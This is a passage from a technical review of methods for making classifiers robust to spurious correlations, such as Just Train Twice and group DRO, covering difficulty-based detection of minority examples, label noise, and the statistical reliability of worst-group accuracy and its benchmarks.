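The benchmarks so far treat groups of equal size as the target. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other mixtures work as well. They computed the accuracy of the best linear classifier for many mixtures of four groups, weighting each group equally. Balanced data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixtures from each of four data sets and confirmed that many unbalanced mixtures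 do about as well as balanced ones.

They also derived the direction in which a small change to the mixture raises predicted accuracy fastest. This direction isn't always towards equal groups. In three examples chosen because the two directions differed, adding and removing data along the derived direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards equal groups did.

One of these examples used 9,000 pictures made in the style of Waterbirds. Upsampling to equal groups left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.6% compared with 37.6% before. Upsampling to the derived mixture raised it to 54.1%, and subsampling to the derived mixture raised it to 84.8%. The large difference between upsampling and subsampling is what the geometric and memorisation explanations predict. (For subsampling to equal groups, Pan and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over the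 groups of 77.7%. An average can't be lower than the lowest value, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

The theory behind the derived direction assumes a noisy core feature, so the best classifier uses the cue whenever the cue is informative. The theory therefore doesn't describe tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. It also requires estimating how well each feature separates its two values, and this estimate can be inaccurate when the data are noisy.

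### What the remedies cost

A classifier that stops using the cue loses accuracy on examples where the cue still predicts the label. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer on balanced data lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to 91%. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often the minority will appear in use and how serious errors on it are.

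The need for group labels is often the larger drawback. Even methods that train without them usually need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four data sets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 17.2 for upsampling groups, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling groups. These losses are larger than the differences between most of the methods. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that the validation sets used to choose settings rest on unrealistic assumptions.

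Labels help only with the groups that someone thought to label. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that any population with at least two groups contains at least one group for which either ordinary training is already optimal for the other groups, or some optimal solution to group DRO on the other groups has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does. Omitting a group need not harm it, but developers may not know in advance which groups will matter. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the medically relevant groups of patients changed with new variants and vaccination, so a model balanced for the groups known early on could have failed on later ones.

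## Whether difficulty can reveal minority examples without group labels

Most of the remedies that work best require knowing which training examples belong to the minority, and developers often don't. A hospital may have a diagnosis for every X-ray but no record of which ones show a chest drain. Many methods therefore use difficulty as a substitute for group labels. A network that relies on a cue should misclassify the examples that contradict it, or learn them late, so developers can give extra weight to hard examples.

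An example can be hard for several reasons, so difficulty alone does not show that it comes from a minority subgroup. How useful difficulty is for finding minority examples depends on how many of the hard examples come from the minority.

### Training twice

The best-known method of this kind comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after a limited number of passes through the data.
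2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Make a new training set that repeats each example in the error set many times and includes every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.

The table shows how well the error set captured the worst group, the one on which the ordinarily trained model had the lowest accuracy. Recall is the share of that group's training examples in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set from that group. All figures are percentages.

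| Data set | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 87.5 | 19.1 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 94.7 | 9.4 | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 96.9 | 7.8 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The method closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example. Yet most of each error set came from outside the worst group. On Waterbirds, the figures imply an error set of about 258 pictures, more than half of them from the majority groups: 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. The rest were 49 waterbirds on land and 69 landbirds on water.

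Such an error set can still be useful if its pictures are repeated in training. If each one appears 50 times in the second network's training data and every other picture appears once, the share of birds on mismatched backgrounds rises from 5% to about 35%. The error set's many waterbirds on water also help, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the original training set. When Liu and colleagues removed these pictures from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from balancing the classes, which developers can do without measuring difficulty.

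Another test replaced each picture in the error set with a random picture from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The error set seems to work as a rough estimate of group membership, and it doesn't matter much which individual pictures the network misclassified.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The loss for the biased network multiplies each example's usual gradient by a power of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so it concentrates on examples it already gets right. The other network, which is the one developers will use, gives each example the weight

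L_biased / (L_biased + L_main),

where each L is the example's loss under one of the networks. A minority example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while a majority example with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1. On coloured digits where 99.5% of training examples had the colour that matched their class, accuracy on a test set with no such correlation rose from 35.3% to 63.4%.

### When the signal exists

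*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves, in a simplified model of wide networks, that loss separates majority from minority examples early in training if the network learns the spurious cue faster than the core feature. For an initial period, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example, so their losses fall on opposite sides of 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero.

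Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what share of the errors should then come from the minority. If the majority share is p and the network's prediction departs from the cue with probability ε, that share is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

With the proportions of Waterbirds and an ε of 2%, minority examples make up about 72% of the errors. At an ε of 5%, they make up only about half, because the network makes about as many errors on the large majority group as on the minority. The formula also assumes that the network misclassifies nearly all minority examples, but Liu and colleagues' error set contains only about half of them.

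Difficulty becomes less useful for finding minority examples when training runs long. Fully trained networks such as those of Sagawa and colleagues fit almost every training picture, so an error set would contain almost nothing. In the four-point data, the ratio between the groups' losses persists however long training lasts, but a large network that memorises individual examples need not preserve which group has the higher loss. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they stopped the first network after 40 to 60 passes, and worse results much earlier or later.

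Once a remedy starts to work and the network relies less on the cue, its mistakes also become a poorer guide to which examples contradict the cue. Liu and colleagues updated the error set during the second network's training, using that network's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes and 77.1% with updates every 10.

Nam and colleagues found no useful difference in loss between minority and majority examples when the cue was harder to learn than the core feature. In one pair of tests, 99% of the training digits had the colour that went with their class. Networks trained to recognise the digit reached only 50.3% accuracy on test data without the correlation, compared with 96.4% after unbiased training. When the task was to recognise the colour and the digit was the cue, the losses of the two groups were nearly indistinguishable, so they could not be used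 to identify minority examples. However, accuracy stayed at almost 100%, so the networks did not need correcting.

### A signal after training has finished

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for minority examples using a network that already fits its training data. The method blurs each training picture and checks whether the network's predicted label changes. It then splits each class into pictures whose prediction changed and those whose prediction didn't, and trains a new network, sampling all these groups equally often.

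The table compares the Waterbirds pictures that this test flags with those in Liu and colleagues' error set. The error-set figures are approximate because most come from the group proportions Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | Training pictures | In the error set of Just Train Twice | Prediction changes after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 37% | 70.7% |
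| Waterbird on land | 56 | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 13% | 3.5% |

Across both minority groups, blurring has 70.4% recall and 36.6% precision, while the error set has about 49% recall and about 46% precision. The comparison is rough because the networks differed. Blurring finds many more of the landbirds on water, the minority group in the larger class.

Retraining on the groups found by blurring raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. The method therefore recovered most of the benefit of the labels, but the evidence comes from one run on one data set. Kumar did not vary the amount of blur or compare the method with others under the same conditions.

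Kumar attributes this to the network memorising minority pictures individually, which makes their labels fragile. Blurring could also produce this pattern without memorisation, because it removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the broad colours of the background. Suppose shape contributes 2 to a picture's score, and the background adds 1 for majority pictures and subtracts 1 for minority pictures. If blurring reduces shape's contribution to 0.8, the majority margin falls from 3 to 1.8 and the minority margin from 1 to −0.2, so only the minority prediction changes. Damaging the background while leaving the bird intact would help distinguish the two explanations.

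### Wrong labels and other hard examples

The main objection to all these methods is that examples can be hard for reasons other than belonging to a minority group. A wrong label, a half-hidden bird or an unusual member of the majority can also produce a high loss. If some groups are inherently harder to classify, for example because their medical scans are noisier, their examples will look difficult even without a misleading cue.

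Wrong labels are especially damaging because the majority is so large. Consider the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, a 95% majority and 10% of labels wrong. A network that follows the cue perfectly would misclassify 95 mislabelled majority examples and 45 correctly labelled minority examples, so only 32% of its error set would be useful. With 20% of labels wrong, the useful share would fall to 17%.

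Experiments with added label noise support this calculation:

- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, found that 10% label noise was enough to impair methods based on high loss on Waterbirds and CelebA.
- *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) flipped labels in MultiNLI at random, and Just Train Twice did poorly even at a low noise rate.
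- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that Just Train Twice identified a simple minority group reasonably well in clean data. In a synthetic task with label noise, it gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled points, and the second model memorised them.

A loss function that resists label noise doesn't prevent mislabelled examples from being mixed in with minority examples. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) used one in the first step of a two-step method called RAD. The model still misclassified the true minority examples at every noise level, as intended. But correct predictions on mislabelled majority examples also counted as errors, so as noise increased, more of these examples entered the error set and outnumbered the minority examples.

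Oh and colleagues propose selecting examples by the model's uncertainty instead, which depends on the spread of the predicted probabilities and not on the recorded label. On the four-point data, a linear classifier with a core weight of 2 and a cue weight of 1 gives a minority example a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. A majority example with the wrong label has a margin of −3 and a loss of 3.05, so ranking by loss puts it far above the minority example. But the classifier gives 95% probability to one class for the majority example and only 73% for the minority example, so ranking by uncertainty puts the minority example higher.

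Oh and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, whereas they are more common among examples with high loss. Neural networks need extra safeguards because they can memorise wrong labels and be overconfident about minority examples. A network may also be uncertain about both a clearly visible bird on a mismatched background and a half-hidden bird, so uncertainty doesn't distinguish them.

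*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe. Random label errors are scattered, so no simple rule selects them. With label noise, the method did considerably better than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA. It could still treat systematic errors, such as wrong labels on the scans from one make of scanner, as a minority group.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* measures how well several scores detect minority examples without group labels. One score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. Another counts how often the network classifies an example correctly and later misclassifies it during training. The paper reports average precision, which is high when minority examples rank near the top and close to the minority's share of the data when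 the ranking is random.

EL2N and uncertainty did substantially better than random ranking on all five data sets in the main comparison. The forgetting count had an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for random ranking. Its advantage was smaller on MetaShift, a collection of photographs with misleading backgrounds, where it reached 35.9% against 30.4%. Scores based on a picture's distance from typical examples gave little information on the more realistic data sets. On UrbanCars-C, for example, distance from the centre of the class had an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for random ranking.

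### Which hard examples teach the cue

Methods that select data by difficulty sometimes discard the hardest examples, which is the opposite of what Just Train Twice does. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) shows why this can also reduce reliance on a cue.

They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded its error on each one early in training. Because the pictures had no added cue, this error estimated how hard each one was to classify from the core feature. They then drew a line through 100 pictures of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). At test time, they drew the same line through every picture of another class.

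When the 100 training pictures were the easiest ones, the line caused almost no errors on the test pictures once the network was trained. The network learned to use the line in the first few passes but later stopped relying on it. When the 100 pictures were the hardest ones, the trained network misclassified nearly all of the test pictures. Its reliance on the line rose faster and faster as the 100 pictures became harder.

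The geometric explanation predicts this result, because the max-margin classifier uses the cue to help classify majority examples that lie close to the boundary on the core feature. Majority examples that are hard to classify from the core feature and minority examples that are hard for the model can both have high loss, but training on the former encourages the network to use the cue, while training on the latter discourages it.

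Mulchandani and Kim also trained networks to distinguish men from women in CelebA when 10% of the men and none of the women in the training set wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of these pictures, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

This training set contains no minority examples to detect. The pictures with glasses were also spread evenly across the range of difficulty, so loss couldn't be used to tell which pictures carried the cue. Nam and colleagues saw similar losses across groups when the cue was harmless, but here the cue caused serious errors. Similar losses are therefore not enough to show that a cue is harmless.

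When the cue is this weak, developers can discard the hardest pictures in each class without knowing which contain glasses. In Waterbirds, the same procedure would mostly discard minority pictures. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there and removed the hardest pictures only from the majority groups, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 75.9%. Their pruning method works without group labels only when the cue has little effect on difficulty, and developers would need to know whether this is true before using it.

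*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* compared training sets from Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C that had the same number of pictures from each group. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when the sets used the hardest pictures in each group instead of random ones. Difficulty can help find minority pictures, but the hardest ones aren't necessarily the best to train on.

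### Separating the two kinds of difficulty

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* scores each example separately for the cue and the core feature. It first trains a network with more and more weight on low-loss examples, so that the network learns mainly the cue. It then freezes this network and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second's output. Because the first network already accounts for the cue, this pushes the second towards the core feature. An example's cue score is its average loss over the first network's training, and its core-feature score is its average loss over the second's.

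The method selects examples with a high cue score, which probably belong to the minority, and uses the core score to fill the remaining places. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for networks trained on 10% of each data set.

| How the 10% was chosen | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
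| Separate cue and core scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Groups balanced using labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

A single difficulty score works well on Waterbirds but does much worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, so testing it only on Waterbirds would give too favourable an impression. Selecting 10% of the training set may also suit Waterbirds, because that is about 480 pictures, enough for all 240 minority pictures and an equal number from the majority.

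To check the core score, the researchers trained another network on the birds without their backgrounds. For the 100 pictures with the highest core scores, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.918. This supports the claim that the core score measures how hard the bird itself is to classify, though a mislabelled bird would be hard with or without its background.

Garg and colleagues build the groups they discover into the classifier as a tree of output units. After a round of training, each class splits into an "easy" branch for examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. The next round trains the network to predict both the class and the branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The network reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy without using group labels in training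 or validation.

On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people captured 73.3% of blond men, but the hard branch for non-blond people captured 28.7% of non-blond women, the largest group in the data. Garg and colleagues warn that the method fails if the minority's features are easy to learn, and that severe class imbalance can fill a hard branch with misrouted majority examples.

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to verify that a hard example is hard because of a cue. They compare how several pretrained networks represent the same examples, and in each representation they flag examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. Then, in the network they want to repair, they shrink the features that distinguish flagged from unflagged examples. They count only the examples that move back to their labelled class as likely minority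 examples.

This test should reject many wrong labels. If a photo of a waterbird on water has the label "landbird", reducing the background's influence still leaves a waterbird, so the example shouldn't move towards the landbirds. The method had the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks among the compared methods that use no group labels, but that result alone doesn't show how well it handles label noise.

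### Hidden use of group labels

Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for its training examples, but it uses them in the validation set to choose when to stop training the first network, how many times to repeat the examples that network misclassified, and how strongly to penalise large weights. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. With its settings also chosen by average accuracy, Learning from Failure dropped further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

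The method needs few of these labels. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with 119 labelled validation pictures, but only 76.0% with about 60. To build even a small labelled set, someone must still know what the cue is and find examples that contradict it.

The standard validation set for Waterbirds is also unusually informative. About half of its 1,199 pictures have mismatched backgrounds, so it contains roughly 600 minority pictures, compared with 240 in the training set. A developer who has group labels for these pictures could use them for training, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, which did considerably better than Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

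Some recent methods use the validation labels more extensively. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the training data by margin without group labels, but they use group labels in the validation set to track candidate networks, refit the final layer, tune its penalty and choose the best result. They state this openly and compare their method with others that have the same access. Still, readers could wrongly take a description such as "no training-group labels" to mean that the method needs no group labels at all.

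Garg and colleagues avoid this dependence by choosing settings based on the lowest validation accuracy among the groups their method discovers. This measure closely followed true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks, but it could fail if the discovered groups miss the real minority. Kumar's test removes the need to choose a stopping time, but someone still has to choose the type and strength of the perturbation.

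A fair test would fix the stopping time, the weights, the amount of blur and similar choices before anyone looked at group labels. If a method uses labelled validation examples, it should be compared with simple baselines trained on the same examples. Researchers should report the precision and recall of detection as well as final accuracy. They should also compare each method with plain class balancing, which accounts for part of the gain from Just Train Twice.

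The test data should also differ from the benchmarks used to develop the methods. Even researchers who never use the Waterbirds group labels know that the cue is the background and that birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare. A stronger test would use new data with several cues of different strengths, some wrong labels, and a group with poor-quality images. Independent researchers could withhold the group labels until every team had submitted its list of suspected minority examples and its final classifier.

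## What worst-group accuracy measures

Most comparisons between remedies use worst-group accuracy, but a low score can have several causes. Suppose a classifier labels only 60% of waterbirds on land correctly. The classifier may rely on the background, the birds in those pictures may be hard to recognise on any background, or the test set may by chance contain an unusual number of difficult birds. Distinguishing these causes requires further measurements.

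### Sampling error

The CelebA test set has 19,962 images, of which 180 (about 0.9%) show blond men. If a classifier labels 85% of these correctly, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 180), or 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. At an accuracy near 50%, the interval extends about 7 points either way.

Waterbirds has larger test groups. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 642 waterbirds on land in the test set and 133 in the validation set. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margins of error are 2.8 and 6.1 points, respectively, so developers choose settings using a noisier score than the one they report.

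Repeating the training doesn't reveal sampling error in worst-group accuracy, because every run uses the same test images. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% for ordinary training on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs. But the worst group has 180 test images, so the 95% sampling margin at that accuracy is about 7 points.

Two methods are easier to compare when tested on the same pictures, since both face the same difficult ones, but a small lead can still be luck. Suppose they disagree on 15 of the 180 pictures, and one is right on 10 of these and the other on 5, a lead of 2.8 percentage points. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

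Taking the lowest of several scores adds a downward bias. Suppose four groups each have 180 test images and a true accuracy of 85%. At least one group will usually score below 85% by chance, so worst-group accuracy averages about 82%. With eight such groups, it averages about 81%. The bias nearly disappears when one group is far behind the others, because that group scores lowest in almost every sample. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the benefit of a remedy that equalizes accuracy across groups. In CelebA only one group is small, so the bias at equal accuracies would be a little over 1 point.

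Sampling error can make measured worst-group accuracy much lower than the true value when there are many small groups. NICO++, one of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, has 60 classes and six attributes, which gives 360 possible groups for 17,483 test images, or about 49 images per group. If every group had 49 images and a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest measured accuracy would average between 68% and 69%. The real groups probably vary in size, which would widen the gap. Some methods in Yang and colleagues' results scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, as we would expect if the worst group had only a handful of images.

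Average accuracy is less sensitive to estimation error in small groups. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights the Waterbirds test groups by their training shares because estimates for small groups are uncertain. Waterbirds on land then count for 1.2% of the average, so a 5-point error in that group's estimated accuracy moves the average by 0.06 points.

### Separating the cue from real difficulty

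The most direct test for reliance on the background is to show a classifier the same birds on different backgrounds. If it labels 190 of 200 waterbirds correctly on water and 150 of the same 200 on land, the 20-point drop can't come from differences between the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues used plain grey backgrounds for a similar purpose. But a new background can also hide a bird, as dark trees would hide a dark duck, so researchers should use many backgrounds of each kind. The test is harder to run on CelebA because changing a person's apparent sex also alters the rest of the face.

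Researchers can also compare groups at matched core difficulty. They would first estimate how hard each bird is to classify without its background, then compare birds of similar difficulty. Suppose a classifier gets these results:

| Birds | Share of majority | Majority accuracy | Share of minority | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shape | 80% | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Unclear shape | 20% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

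Overall accuracy is 90% for the majority and 66% for the minority, a gap of 24 points. If the minority had the majority's mix of shapes, its accuracy would be 82% and the gap would be 8 points. If the majority had the minority's mix instead, the gap would be 14 points. The share of the gap that comes from shape therefore depends on which group's mix we use, and researchers should report both results. The model that estimates difficulty must not rely on the cue, or it will wrongly rate minority birds as hard to classify from the core feature.

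Another test is to train the same network with balanced groups. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this on Waterbirds in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, starting from random weights. Worst-group accuracy was 12.8% with ordinary training and about 51% when every batch contained equal numbers from each group. Random guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so balancing stopped the network from doing worse than chance on the minority but didn't teach it to recognise birds. With pretrained weights, balancing gave 88.1%. The birds are therefore recognisable, but the training set is too small to teach a network the difference between the two classes from scratch.

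Joshi and colleagues also built SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of 42,000 training photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In each class, pictures with the usual background outnumber the others by 20 to 1. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly labelled 89.9% of small dogs indoors but only 8.3% of small dogs outdoors. Balanced batches and data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 49.1%. Guessing would give 25%. The remaining errors could reflect real difficulty, the small number of distinct minority pictures, or mistakes in the group labels, which came from another model.

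A classifier can also still rely partly on the cue after balanced training. Repeating minority pictures doesn't remove the geometric skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that even a network trained on data with neither skew was not fully robust. A gap that remains after balancing therefore doesn't prove that the group is inherently harder.

*Mind the Tail* (2026) proposes choosing training pictures that cover many visual concepts. On Waterbirds, 18.8% of the chosen pictures had mismatched backgrounds, compared with less than 10% for the rival selection methods. Random subsets with matched group proportions raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, still below the concept-based selection. Worst-group accuracy therefore seems to depend on which birds and scenes represent each group, as well as on the proportions of the groups.

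Joshi and colleagues tested how each cause affects worst-group accuracy by placing handwritten digits from five classes on coloured patches, with 99.5% of each class on its usual colour. Ordinary training scored 0% with large patches, 66.0% with medium ones and 97.0% with small ones, although the digits were equally hard in each case. When they kept the patches large and added noise to the digits, ordinary training stayed at 0%, while group DRO fell from 74.8% to 67.2%. A network that relies only on colour scores 0% however clear the digits are, so its score doesn't measure core difficulty.

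Yang and colleagues also found that classifiers can do badly on rare groups even without a misleading cue. They sorted 12 data sets by their main problem and trained more than 10,000 models. Retraining only the classifier on balanced data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9 where it was unequal class sizes. It made no difference where one kind of background or patient was rare, and accuracy fell slightly where the test set contained kinds absent from training.

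### Raising the score by moving the threshold

A classifier can also improve its worst-group accuracy by changing its decision threshold, without learning anything new about the core feature. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 men who are not blond. In those proportions, a classifier with a strict threshold might correctly label 45% of the blond men and 99.5% of the others. About 65% of the men it labeled blond would then be blond. If a looser threshold raised accuracy on blond men to 90% and lowered it on the others to 95%, only 27% of the men it labeled blond would be blond.

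Worst-group accuracy has doubled here, although the classifier may still rank the men in exactly the same order. Yang and colleagues found that real models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medical diagnosis, low precision means many false alarms. Calculating AUROC separately for men and women would help distinguish a better model from a looser threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

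### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that a method with high worst-group accuracy on one benchmark often does not do well on others. In the results they examined, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. This suggests that worst-group accuracy does not measure one general ability.

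They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods most similarly to other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the two models on the worst test group:

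K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ].

If the reweighted model assigns 80% probability to a picture's correct label and the ordinary model assigns 20%, the log ratio is 1.39. A K near zero means reweighting hardly helps. K reflects both how strongly the cue correlates with the label and how easily the model can learn each feature. On Waterbirds, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

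The table shows most of the results. The two spreads are standard deviations, in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as their K values move apart, so higher is better. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses pictures from Asia and Europe, but it is hard to see where a picture comes from, so the dataset has no practical cue.

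| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
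| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the last. MultiNLI's result is doubtful because Bell and colleagues warn that K isn't comparable between image and language networks, and most of the other benchmarks use images. They also object to CelebA on ethical grounds because its labels allow only two genders, and say that nobody should use it as a benchmark.

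K was low for NICO++ and for Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world. This suggests that spurious correlations aren't the main reason for low accuracy on their worst groups. For NICO++, another possible reason is that at least one group has no training examples for reweighting to emphasise.

Sampling error may also explain part of the disagreement between NICO++ and Waterbirds. In Yang and colleagues' main results, where methods had no group labels, last-layer retraining had the highest NICO++ score, at 38.0% with a standard deviation of 3.8. A ranking that changes this much between settings is weak evidence about which method is best.

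Bell and colleagues advise developers to average results only over valid benchmarks, or to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. Dropping the invalid benchmarks changed the recommended method from group DRO to resampling, which did better on six of nine data sets. The closest-benchmark rule did at least as well as both kinds of averaging on five of eight data sets, but it did 7.7 points worse than resampling on MetaShift and averaged about half a point lower over all eight. Calculating K also requires group labels, and a developer with enough of them could compare the methods directly.

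### Cues that nobody labelled

Worst-group accuracy is measured only on labeled groups. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of waterbirds on land in bright pictures and 65% in dark ones. If bright and dark pictures are equally common, the group's accuracy is 80%, and the benchmark doesn't show the lower accuracy on dark pictures.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the standard group labels don't cover every spurious cue. A remedy could therefore stop a classifier from relying on the labelled cue and achieve high worst-group accuracy, while the classifier still relies on another cue.

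In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found unlabelled cues by accident while using a tool that groups pictures by which parts of them influenced a network. On a CelebA hair-colour task, they expected the tool to separate men from women, but it often grouped the pictures by background colour. On microscope images of tissue, it picked out pictures partly covered by a black bar, and the bar appeared only in the healthy class. Because they had no labels for these cues, they couldn't measure the harm the cues caused.

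### Validation data and the baseline

Published worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on CelebA ranges from 36% in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments to 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues', excluding Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped run at 25%. Sampling error can't explain a range of more than 40 points on the same task. Training details and the rule for choosing the final model each account for some of it.

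Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point.

| Choose the model with the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average over six data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
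| AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

This result is encouraging because worst-class accuracy needs no group labels. It works well on CelebA partly because the smaller class, blond people, also contains the worst group. It would work less well with two equal classes and a validation set that matched the training data. Suppose 5% of each class is in the minority. A model that gets 99% of the majority and 40% of the minority right has an accuracy of 96.1% in each class. A second model that gets 95% of the majority and 90% of the minority right has an accuracy of 94.8%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore choose the first model, which relies on the cue.

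Waterbirds avoids this problem only because half of its validation pictures, like its test pictures, have mismatched backgrounds. Joshi and colleagues' baseline shows how much tuning on those validation pictures can matter. Ordinary training with pretrained weights scored 65.7% on the worst group. Adding data augmentation raised this to 74.9%, and stopping training at the best worst-group validation score as well raised it to 80.1%. Average accuracy stayed between 97% and 98% throughout, so it would have shown little of the improvement.

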